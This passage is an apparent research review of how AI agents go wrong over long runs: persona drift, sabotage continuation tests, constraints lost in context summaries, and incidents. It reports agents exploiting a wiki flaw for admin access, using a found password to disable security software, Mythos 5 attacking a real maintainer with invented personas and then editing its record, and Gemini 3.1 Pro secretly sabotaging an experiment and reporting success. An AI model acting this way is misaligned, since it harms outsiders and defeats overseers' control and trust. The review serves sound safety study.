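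The models often recognised that their answers were harmful. About two-thirds of the reasoning behind bad answers contained words such as "harm", "dangerous" or "reckless". In one example, the model reasoned that warning an untrained diver would break the pattern of incorrect answers, so it told the diver that nothing bad would happen. An instruction to prioritise safety reduced Gemini 3 Pro's rate of bad answers from 24.2% to 1.2%, and an instruction to prioritise the context raised it to 41.2%. This looks more like imitation than a changed goal, because the model is weighing safety against following the context, and a short instruction can shift the balance.

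The false-belief result is more troubling for agents, because nobody asked for harm and an agent can easily come across a page of confident errors in old files or on the web. However, all the examples came in a single message that looked like a pattern to complete, and Afonin and colleagues didn't test examples spread over many turns. When they mixed true answers with the false ones, the rates fell sharply, though not to zero, and a working agent's context is mostly correct. They also found that 64 examples of insecure code had no effect on any of the four models they tried, which is somewhat reassuring for coding agents, since they read a lot of bad code.

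### Leaving the assistant character

Nardo's Waluigi conjecture was that a chatbot can slip into a bad character and get stuck there. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured shifts in a model's character from its internal activity. They recorded this activity while three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average activity across the roles from the activity of its normal assistant character to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis shows how far it is from its normal character.

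Other AI models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed close to their normal character during coding and writing help, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened without any jailbreak and sometimes had serious results. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted steadily from the assistant character and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

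When Lu and colleagues put models in various roles and then made a harmful request, the models complied more often the further they had moved from the assistant character (correlations between 0.39 and 0.52). Distance doesn't always lead to harm, since the role of an angel is about as far from the assistant as that of a demon. Keeping the models' internal activity within its normal range cut harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

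One study found little sign that a model stays stuck after drifting. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the next turn, but only about 10% of the change from its previous position. The model seems to respond mostly to what it has just read, so an ordinary question might return it to normal. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a user's messages also depend on how the conversation has gone.

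These results are mostly reassuring for the storage agent. At each step it usually reads a folder listing or an error message, which resembles the bounded technical requests that kept the models in character. The results are more worrying for a companion chatbot, whose ordinary use consists of the conversations that moved the models furthest. Lu and colleagues didn't test agents that work in a loop with tools, so applying their results to the storage agent is a guess.

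### Continuing a run that has gone wrong

If models rarely start misbehaving on their own, testers can instead give a model a run that is already going wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has done this for research sabotage, in which an AI research assistant at an AI company secretly undermines the company's safety research.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests of whether a model would start sabotage unprompted. In some tasks, the model helps with research that could lead to its own replacement. Other versions remove that threat or change the purpose of the research, to show whether either affects what the model does. The tests found no confirmed case of sabotage in four models.

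*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues) includes a continuation test, in which the model's earlier reasoning and actions have already begun an attempt at sabotage. UK AISI worked with Anthropic to run this test on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, as well as on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Models sometimes carried on with the sabotage.

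As with the fund managers, a clean run seems less likely to turn bad than a bad run is to stay bad. A continuation test measures the recovery rate in the two-state model, not the entry rate, which is how often clean runs turn bad.

Another weakness of the measurement is that the model may notice it didn't write the prefill. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this using trivial preferences, such as independent versus blockbuster games, so that safety training wouldn't influence the result. They inserted text in which the model argued for the option it doesn't usually choose, then asked it whether someone had tampered with its messages. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an untouched message.

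Opus 4.5 went back to its usual choice more often than it reported tampering. When the prefill was in its reasoning, it went back in nearly half of the cases. A model can therefore abandon a prefill without giving any sign that it recognised one.

When Wang and colleagues prefilled runs with seriously misaligned actions and then asked Opus 4.5 whether it had written them, it denied writing 88% of them. The test had no real runs for comparison, because nobody had examples of Opus 4.5 misbehaving that badly by itself, so the model may deny any shameful action, including its own. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly every coding run, including most of its own successful ones. Some of Opus 4.5's correct denials also relied on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the prefilled messages, which the model mentioned as a clue.

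If a model abandons a bad run because it recognises that it did not write the text, a continuation test will make the model look safer than it is, since its own bad runs would not contain that clue. The goal-reversal test avoids this problem because the model writes its own record. A better continuation test would also use the model's own text, by collecting the rare runs in which the model goes wrong unaided and restarting them from that point.

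### Are long runs just incoherent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hot Mess of AI* that when capable models fail at long, complex tasks, their failures are likely to be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Hägele and colleagues had each model attempt each question at least 30 times, using science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has high bias, and one that picks a different answer each time has high variance. Error is the variance plus the square of the bias, and they call the variance's share of the error "error-incoherence".

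This share grew with the length of the model's reasoning and the number of its actions in every setting measured. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the trend, because among attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, also suggests that agents can lose coherence over long runs. Menon and colleagues cite it as finding that even capable models can fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens, and that models differ widely.

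If these results hold for agents in general, they are evidence against the most alarming kind of drift, because an agent that fails differently each time is unlikely to carry out a harmful project over several hundred steps. The results are less reassuring about single irreversible actions, since the company loses the same files whether the storage agent deleted them for a reason or by accident.

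The measure can also classify a reliable failure as incoherence if its trigger is rare. Suppose the storage agent deletes customer files in 1% of its runs, and each run is scored 1 for a deletion and 0 for none. The average error is 0.01. The bias is also 0.01, so its square is 0.0001, which is 1% of the error. The other 99% is variance. The split would be the same if all the failures had one cause, such as a summary that dropped the rule, and the agent always responded by deleting every former customer's folder. For any failure of this kind with frequency *p*, the variance share is 1 − *p*.

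Hägele and colleagues use a similar squared score for coding tasks, comparing the agent's results on a set of automatic checks with a perfect result. The arithmetic doesn't undermine their finding about length, since longer attempts failed about as often as shorter ones. But it does make variation between runs weak evidence of how an agent acts within a run after something triggers a change in its behavior. The researchers also limit their claim to tasks with clear targets, and expect bias to become the larger part of the error when developers have trained a model on a badly specified objective.

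*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how an accident can cause a lasting error. Qwen3-8B, a small model, processed 400 records one at a time and wrote a running count with each answer. It never miscounted in 8,000 steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs and rarely recovered. Separately, Serval added ten to the count in one of the model's earlier answers, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs.

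In each run, the model took one wrong value from its own record and kept repeating it. It wasn't pursuing anything, and Serval makes no claim about goals. A hasty note about a folder could affect the storage agent for two days in the same way. A reminder of the correct count before each new record fixed the error within one or two steps in every run. But when Serval repeated the full rules before every record, the model began to make mistakes in recognising duplicates within 25 steps in every run.

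## Limits lost when context is summarised

In the drift experiments, something in the agent's record made it go wrong. An agent can also go wrong because text is no longer in its context. If a compaction summary leaves out "never delete customer files" and the scaffold hasn't pinned the rule, the storage agent continues the clean-up without that rule.

### Why the task survives and the prohibition doesn't

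An agent clearing folders to free up storage might have been given a rule about customer files. A summary of its work would naturally list the folders it has cleared, the folders that remain and the space it has freed, which all help with the next step. The agent doesn't need the rule until it opens a customer's folder, so a summary could omit it and still seem complete.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, suspect that summaries lose limits because a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it needs the limits only to continue correctly. Their summarising prompt asked for any constraints that should persist, but the models often dropped them anyway. An agent can also recover a forgotten task more easily than a forgotten rule, because it can reopen its files to see what it has done, while a rule that the user typed into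 the conversation may exist nowhere else.

Real coding sessions show the same pattern. Salle and colleagues used a language model to find 269 constraints that users had stated before compaction in 44 sessions with agents. The next summary lost 19% of them overall. It lost 6% of the feature requirements, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could do or touch. The storage company's rule belongs to this last group.

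### Three factors, varied separately

Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent tested what agents do once a limit has gone. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, gave agents ordinary jobs in a simulated workplace, such as sorting a mailbox or moving a dataset. They varied three things independently:

- **Pressure.** Some agents had a deadline, a shortage of storage or a similar reason to hurry.
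- **Missing limits.** In some runs, the scaffold replaced the history partway through with a progress summary that left out the limits.
- **A forbidden action.** In some runs, a tool that would break the limits became available late in the job. The agent could still finish properly, for example by reporting a problem and waiting.

Ying and colleagues counted a loss of control only if the agent did something unauthorised that changed the simulated environment. Considering a forbidden action, or attempting one that the system blocked, didn't count.

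The five models tested were GPT-5.6 Luna, MiniMax-M2.7, DeepSeek-V4-flash, GLM-5.3-flash and hy4-preview. In the first experiment, each model made five attempts at each of six kinds of work under every combination of the three factors, eight in all, for a total of 1,200 runs. Each row below combines the runs with and without pressure, for a total of 300.

| Limits | Forbidden action | Runs with loss of control |
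|---|---|---|
| In the context | Not available | 0% |
| In the context | Available | 9.3% |
| Missing | Not available | 0% |
| Missing | Available | 55% |

We learn little from the two zeros, because an agent can't use a forbidden tool it doesn't have. The useful comparison is between 9.3% and 55%. Pressure had a much smaller effect. When the limits were missing and the action was available, pressure raised the rate from 49% to 61%, though one of the five models did slightly better under pressure.

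Ying and colleagues then tested agents on ten new kinds of work, always with pressure, missing limits and an available forbidden action. Agents lost control in 62% of 250 runs. By model, the rate ranged from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax-M2.7. By type of work, it ranged from 20% for granting access to accounts to 100% for undoing a failed software release. When they repeated all 250 runs with the limits left in the context, no agent lost control.

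A final experiment tested whether summarising itself causes agents to lose control, adding 100 runs for a total of 1,800. On four kinds of work, agents lost control in 0% of runs with the full history, 0% with a summary that kept the limits and 87% with a summary that omitted them. These four had the highest rates of the ten kinds in the previous experiment, so 62% is a fairer estimate of how often agents lose control when a limit is missing.

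In one job, the operator told the agent to prepare a plan for undoing a failed release but not to carry it out, and to wait for the release owner if a check failed. The check failed. When the summary included these limits, hy4-preview asked the owner what to do. The same model changed the live system when the summary mentioned only the failed check, the possibility of a direct rollback and the goal of recovering the service. Its confident status message gave no sign that a rule was missing.

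### Ignorance or disposition?

The scaffold was designed to drop the limits in every "missing" run. The study therefore measures *p(c)* for a summary without the limits, but not *w(c)*, how often a model would write such a summary.

An agent that has lost a limit may also not know about it. If the storage company had never mentioned customer files, most people would blame the company for the deletion of those files. To measure how much of the effect is due to ignorance, we need to compare agents that lost a limit with agents that never had one.

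Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still followed a policy after their context was summarised, using seven models on nine tasks. The agents received a policy, did some routine work and then got a request that the policy forbade, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. No agent broke the policy while it was still in the context. After a model had summarised the history in its own words, agents broke the policy in 30% of runs. Agents that had never been given a policy carried out the request in 47% of runs.

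Chen also had three language models judge whether the summaries in 81 compacted runs still contained the rule. None of the 18 runs that kept the rule broke it, but 40% of the 63 that lost it did. An agent that has lost a rule behaves much like one that never had it. But two of the tested models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, broke policies more often after losing them than when they had never seen them. Chen suggests this is because the summary makes the pending task look normal. However, each model had only 27 runs per condition, so the difference could be chance.

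Ignorance of the rule explains Chen's results well, because the user asked directly for the forbidden action and the agent had little reason to refuse. It explains less of what Ying and colleagues found, because nobody in their study asked for the forbidden action. In one job, the operator wanted a recommendation about a group of abusive accounts and told the agent not to suspend any. When two models were given the same summary with that limit left out, hy4-preview asked for approval, while DeepSeek-V4-flash suspended five accounts.

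Neither model knew the rule, so not knowing it can't explain the difference between them. A careful contractor who doesn't know whether they may close someone's account will ask first. Removing the rule shows how cautious a model is without one, which is also part of its disposition.

The summary in this job omitted a limit and also broadened the agent's goal. The operator had asked for a recommendation, but the summary changed the objective to containing the abuse campaign and described the accounts as ready for enforcement. Some of the 62% may therefore come from the new wording of the task, although keeping the limits in the summary was enough to prevent harm.

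### How often real summaries lose a rule

In Salle and colleagues' experiments, the agents wrote their own summaries. In one benchmark, they had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping or adapting the original. The rules appeared once, in the first message.

| Model | Rules missing from a summary, on average | Summaries missing all three |
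|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 of 3 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.8 of 3 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.7 of 3 | 80% |

The losses add up because each new summary draws on the previous one. On average, the first summary in a run was missing 0.9 of the three rules, and the tenth was missing 1.9. Ordinary runs would probably have fewer compactions, since Salle and colleagues triggered compaction early to study it. For the two models with windows of about a million tokens, they triggered it when the window was 16% to 38% full, while scaffolds usually wait until about 90%.

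Some agents in this benchmark cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so losing a rule during compaction can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues point out that cheating could instead cause the omission, because an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it in its summary.

Other summarisers do worse. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the methods they tested kept 17% of the constraints on average. No method kept more than 28.6% of another 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects. These figures are probably too pessimistic for the strongest models, because most of the summaries came from small open models or from simple methods that cut text mechanically, and many of the histories were separate conversations joined together.

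One useful experiment measured both whether an agent lost a rule and what it did afterwards. An agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b had to look through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, the step in which the model summarised the history. A scripted message then told the agent to continue without authorising any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

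The summary kept the instruction to wait in 25 sessions and lost it in 75, though nobody scripted the omission. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions, or 37%, and in two of the 25 where the instruction survived. In the weighted sum, a summary without the instruction therefore has a *w(c)* of 0.75 and a *p(c)* of 0.37. For this model and this task, the system as a whole was disposed to delete email without permission.

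Wang and colleagues designed the experiment after a widely reported incident in February 2026. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted that an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had rushed to delete her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. The experiment shows that compaction can produce this kind of failure, but it can't establish whether compaction caused the one Yue described.

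### A rule the model could still read

A rule can lose its effect even without compaction. Shen and colleagues, whose proof about accumulating hazard appeared earlier, also ran an experiment that kept the whole history in context. They call the failure GHOST, short for Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns.

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to back up a data file and then delete it. The conversation then turns to harmless subjects, such as Bauhaus architecture, for about 6,000 tokens. Finally, the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file, without mentioning the backup. In a matched run, the final request repeats the instruction to back up the file first. Shen and colleagues counted a GHOST failure only when the agent did the task safely with the reminder and unsafely without it.

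The researchers built 103 such scenarios, covering email, finance, files and other areas, and ran each one five times. None of the scenarios contained hostile text. GPT-5.5 failed in 11.5% of the matched pairs, four other large models failed in 6.8% to 9.1%, and the small Qwen3.5-4B failed in 27.8%.

GPT-5.5 finished the job unsafely in 12.4% of runs when the request came after a long history, but in only 1% when the same request came after a short one. A user who repeats a request without its condition may have dropped the condition, but the wording was identical in both cases, so the distance from the original instruction seems to matter. For the storage agent, 6,000 tokens is a short distance, because it might read that much in a few folder listings.

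The result doesn't apply directly to a rule like "never delete customer files", because all the rules in this experiment required the agent to take a step before a sensitive action. In Chen's test, GLM-5.1 never broke a policy that it could still read in a history of about 5,900 tokens, and most of those policies prohibited something outright. A request that clashes with a prohibition may remind a model of it, while a request to delete a file doesn't indicate that a backup is missing. This is a guess, since neither experiment compared the two kinds of rule directly.

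Shen and colleagues also built a two-layer defence, STAR-Guard. In the first layer, a language model reads each user message as it arrives and saves any lasting limit in a separate library. When the user later resumes a task, the software finds the limits that apply and adds them to the request. In the second layer, ordinary program code checks each command against those limits before it runs. If the agent tries to delete a file that it hasn't backed up, the code backs up the file before allowing the deletion. If the user has prohibited the deletion, the code blocks it.

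With this defence, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions, and the share of jobs it finished safely rose from 76% to 94%. GHOST failures fell from 27.8% to 1.9% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 8.5% to 3.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, though Llama still finished few jobs safely. For Qwen, the reminders alone cut the rate to 3.7%, and the checks alone cut it to 1.7%. The checks can work only if the first model notices the limit, records it correctly and matches it to the right task. This was relatively easy in the experiment because each scenario had one clear target and one required step.

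### Is a lost limit like a jailbreak?

A summary that omits a company rule counts as an inducing input, because the rule still applies and the model would have followed the rule if it had stayed in context. If the omission was unintentional, the summary is also a natural trigger.

When a summary leaves out a limit, the model loses the information its refusal depended on, whereas a jailbreak gets past a refusal the model would otherwise make.

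In Chen's results, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for rules that an organisation might invent, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders. It raised the rate by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse without being told to, such as wiping a production database or disclosing a customer's social security number. Losing rules when context is summarised probably wouldn't get a model to write malware, which is what many jailbreakers want.

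A lost limit is jailbreak-like only when the rule existed nowhere but in the context. In that case the loss has the same effect as a successful attack, so a company can't truthfully say that its system breaks such rules only when attacked. The loss is poor evidence that the model would defy a rule it can read. A GHOST failure is somewhat stronger evidence because the rule is still present, but the model seems to have overlooked the rule rather than argued its way past it.

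Losing a limit resembles a jailbreak more closely when the summary also changes the task. In one of the inbox sessions, the summary turned an instruction to suggest deletions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails, which the user had never asked for. When Wang and colleagues restated the original limit straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, perhaps because the changed task remained in its context.

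### Keeping the rule out of the summary

Chen describes the loss of rules in summaries as a property of the scaffold, not the model. In the remedy Chen tested, the scaffold pins the rules by keeping them in a separate store and restoring them word for word after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations from 30% to zero across all seven models. In a separate check on three models, agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted actions, so the rules hadn't made them refuse legitimate work.

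Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a running list of constraints, which the scaffold added to each summary. The list captured more than 90% of the constraints. With it, the later model made choices that respected the constraints in 93% to 96% of test questions, about 40 percentage points more than with the summary alone.

This is strong evidence for the engineering view. A storage company that pins its one-line rule removes most of the risk from compaction with almost no effort. However, two findings indicate that whether a rule survives also depends partly on the model. Chen had three models act on each other's summaries and found that the violation rate depended mainly on which model had written the summary. Agents that read GLM's summaries broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs, but GLM itself broke them in 53% of runs after reading DeepSeek's. Salle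 and colleagues also found large differences between models that all used the same scaffold and summarising prompt.

Companies that choose a compaction method by task score may also not notice that it drops rules and needs fixing. Salle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about as well on the tasks no matter how often their context was compacted, even though rules were disappearing from the summaries.

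Pinning works best for a short rule that someone states once. Chen excludes unstated limits. Over a two-day job, many limits are passing remarks that the user later changes or withdraws, so a scaffold that pins them all will eventually enforce one that no longer applies. Pinning also doesn't guarantee obedience. In Ying and colleagues' first experiment, agents with every limit in view still lost control in 9.3% of the runs where a forbidden action was available.

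If the storage agent's summary describes a folder of customer exports as containing only spare copies, the agent can delete the folder even while trying to follow the rule "never delete customer files" at the top of its context. Checks on commands, like those in STAR-Guard, can catch some of these failures, but they need information on which folders belong to customers.

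## Obstacles, tool outputs and hostile content in the environment

The storage agent reads far more text from outside than it writes, and most of it arrives as tool results. The table orders this text by purpose, from text that wasn't written for an AI model to text written to control one.

| What the agent reads | What the person behind it wanted | Why it might push the agent past a limit |
|---|---|---|
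| "Access denied" on a file it needs | To keep people out of the file | The permitted route to the goal has closed |
| Instructions for a task that can't be done as described | To get the task done | Only forbidden routes seem to be left |
| A password in an old script | To make the script run | It opens whatever was blocking the task |
| News that another model will replace the agent, or that someone rejected its work | To make an ordinary decision | The agent could change the outcome by interfering |
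| A hidden order to AI systems in a shared document | To redirect any agent that opens it | The order resembles one from the user |

Only the last row is an attack on the agent. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a March 2026 report by the security company Irregular, distinguishes between an agent that an attacker steers with a jailbreak or prompt injection and an agent that decides on a harmful action without being told to. A filter that looks for hostile instructions may help with the first kind, but it would find nothing in the first four rows.

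### Locked documents and stray passwords

Irregular built a network for a fictional company and put agents to work on it. In one scenario, a user asked when the chief executive would step down and who would take over. The company's wiki had the answer in a shareholders' report that only administrators could open. One agent managed the research, and another, which had an ordinary login, did the searching.

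The searching agent got an "access denied" page, reported the problem and apologised. The managing agent refused to accept this and made increasingly frantic demands. The searching agent then found a security hole in the wiki, gave itself administrator access and returned the answer.

Nobody had asked the agents to break in, and neither agent's instructions mentioned security. But the manager's instructions told it not to take no for an answer and to have its sub-agents work creatively around any obstacles. Irregular points out that designers often write lines like these because they make agents more successful. The error page may also have contributed, because it mentioned earlier vulnerabilities in the wiki software.

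"Access denied" alone produced an apology, so the inducing input was the refusal combined with the demand for success. The company is partly responsible because it wrote that demand, but it wanted a persistent research assistant and wasn't trying to jailbreak anything. The scenario therefore fits the definition of a natural trigger.

Irregular's other two scenarios are weaker examples of conditions that arise on their own, because both start with a malicious user. In one, an intruder asked a backup agent to download malware, and the security software blocked the download. The agent usually stopped there, but in some runs it looked for another way, found an administrator's password in an unrelated script and used it to switch off the protection. In the other, a user pressed two agents to publish a post containing login details, and the agents usually refused.

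Irregular gives no rates for any of the three, so its results show little more than that the behavior can be induced. The password is still informative because the intruder never mentioned it and the agent found it in its own tools folder. Irregular also cites two cases from outside its simulations. In February 2026, an authentication check stopped a coding agent from shutting down a web server, and the agent found another route to full control of the machine instead of reporting the problem. In the other case, a model collected login tokens from its environment, including one it knew belonged to a different user.

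A long clean-up would give the storage agent many similar opportunities. Old company folders tend to contain scripts, and old scripts sometimes contain passwords. Once the agent has opened a script with a password in it, the password stays in its context and is available the next time the service refuses a command.

### The incident at the AI Security Institute

In July 2026, agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked real people during a test of hacking ability. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Seven models made 122 attempts. In 10 of them, the agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total.

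Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 17 must have come from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%). The other five models took no such action in 44 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 searched the internet for words related to the exercise and found a public software project that it took to be part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Willison reproduced a timeline from AISI's technical report that covers 34.5 hours of this run.

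AISI gives several causes:

- The agent was persistent. It kept looking for a way through, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people.
- The task was hard, and in a number of runs AISI had supplied the wrong prompt, so the agent believed that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond it.
- AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, and no monitor watched the runs as they happened.
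- Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed telling.

AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability. Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising given the disabled filters and open internet access. The filters may mask a tendency without removing it. Companies that use the public version of a model have these filters, so AISI's 21% isn't an estimate for ordinary customers. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

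Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, compares the models to a genie. He read the prompt AISI published and thinks the models found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. A commenter on his post quoted a line from the prompt that told the agents not to give up if their first approach failed, which resembles Irregular's "do not take no for an answer".

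If Schneier is right, the prompt was faulty and the agents did roughly what it allowed. One could object that a model shouldn't need to be told not to send malicious code to strangers. The better test of his reading is whether Mythos 5 would have behaved differently if it had known that these people weren't part of the exercise.

### Real people described as simulated

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran that test at UK AISI for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the transcript of the worst run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its code, and compacted it with the method the evaluation had used. The summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the internet.

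This summary looks like a perfect self-generated trigger, since an agent that reads it has no reason to worry about hurting anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced the misleading words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued from the corrected summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the tool results.

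It continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications in place, so the false labels weren't needed to keep the attack going. They may still have helped start it, but the experiment couldn't show this because every version of the summary described a plan already under way. Like the sabotage tests that started from a bad run, this experiment measures recovery.

Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned Mythos 5 directly in the same contexts. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It could still do the wrong thing when it returned to the task. Its answers count against Schneier's reading, since the model recognised the limit that the prompt had left unstated.

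An explicit prohibition worked much better than the information alone. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 samples. That is still a high rate for such a direct order, though a rule carries less weight in a summary than in the system prompt.

Other models did the same to a lesser extent. Järviniemi and colleagues ran ten models, including Mythos 5, through 225 continuations each, and 42% of the runs continued the attack or prepared to. The runs that stopped typically did not undo what the earlier run had done to the maintainer. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

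Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments in the models' reasoning for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In the most common one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project had a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. But plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Another argument was that a responsible exercise would never send anyone to attack a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. The model was treating its knowledge that the attack would be wrong as evidence that the attack was harmless.

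All the bad arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, though the researchers had no access to the training. These arguments excuse carrying on in the same way as "maybe the user is a security professional", except that no user had asked for anything harmful.

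When the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn, Mythos 5 also falsely called him simulated more often as the runs went on, although the evidence didn't support that and the summary contained all 16 clarifications. There were only 25 runs, but they are among the most direct observations of a trigger building up while an agent works.

Excuses like these can also keep a monitor from catching misbehavior. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

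### A hundred simulated challenges

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the same researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for holding back, when it did |
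|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

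The last column gives reasons to be cautious about the low figures. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical difficulties, so it might do worse where an attack is easier. Opus 4.8 might also do worse in a longer test, since it ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

Later Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, which may be because they are better behaved or because they are better at spotting a test of their behaviour. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test, and the later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right. For GPT-6 Astra, the test may instead understate how careful the model is. It correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might take more care with results that it believed.

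How a model behaves when it believes nothing is real still matters for real work. The agents in the July incident called real people simulated, and OpenAI has reported that its models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of the internal traffic it examined. The subagent that argued itself out of a read-only rule had also decided that its job was a test. If a model sometimes reaches that conclusion during ordinary work, the conclusion could itself be a natural trigger.

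### Hard tasks and missing limits

AISI sees good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. The experiments on lost limits by Ying and colleagues appear to conflict with this, since a deadline or a shortage had much less effect than removing the limits from the summary.

The two findings may concern different kinds of pressure. Ying and colleagues left their agents a proper way to finish, even under a deadline. An agent has no acceptable way to finish if it believes its task has no permitted solution and its prompt tells it not to give up. The storage agent would face the milder pressure if the company wanted the clean-up done by Friday, and the more severe pressure if the company demanded more free space than its own files take up.

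AISI's evidence for its view is fairly weak, however. It supplied the wrong prompt by mistake, so it had no controlled comparison, and some agents attacked outsiders even with the right instructions. AISI says the difficulty doesn't fully explain what happened.

The July incident fits the other half of Ying and colleagues' result better, because AISI's agents had no explicit rule about outsiders and so worked throughout in something like the missing-limits condition. When the researchers continued the run, a rule in the summary stopped most of the attacks, but information about the victim stopped none. Having a clear prohibition in the context seems to matter more than the difficulty of the task, although nobody has varied both in one experiment. That experiment would need four groups of runs, with the same exercise solvable or unsolvable and the rule present or absent.

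### Agents that lose an argument or a job

Some text that an agent reads gives it a stake in the outcome. In 2025, Anthropic reported experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The same work covered agents based on 16 leading models and included scenarios of corporate espionage and murder, according to Irregular. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing blackmail in the original tests.

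Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed this up with newer models in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, an AI agent has worked for two months on a fictional project at an AI company. The team plans an experiment that will suppress a model's representations of its own inner states, and the agent has objected out of concern for that model's welfare. The project lead overrules the agent and restricts where it can post.

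In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that open resistance would fail. It secretly changed the experiment to have no effect, then reported a normal, successful run. It admitted the change only after the lead asked pointed questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid something once. The other ten models hid nothing, but each paused the experiment or altered it without permission in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs, and told the team. The context therefore led most of these models to overstep their authority, but not to lie about it.

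Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on some of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low failure rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found a version of the scenario that would make it fail. They also warn that in 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation.

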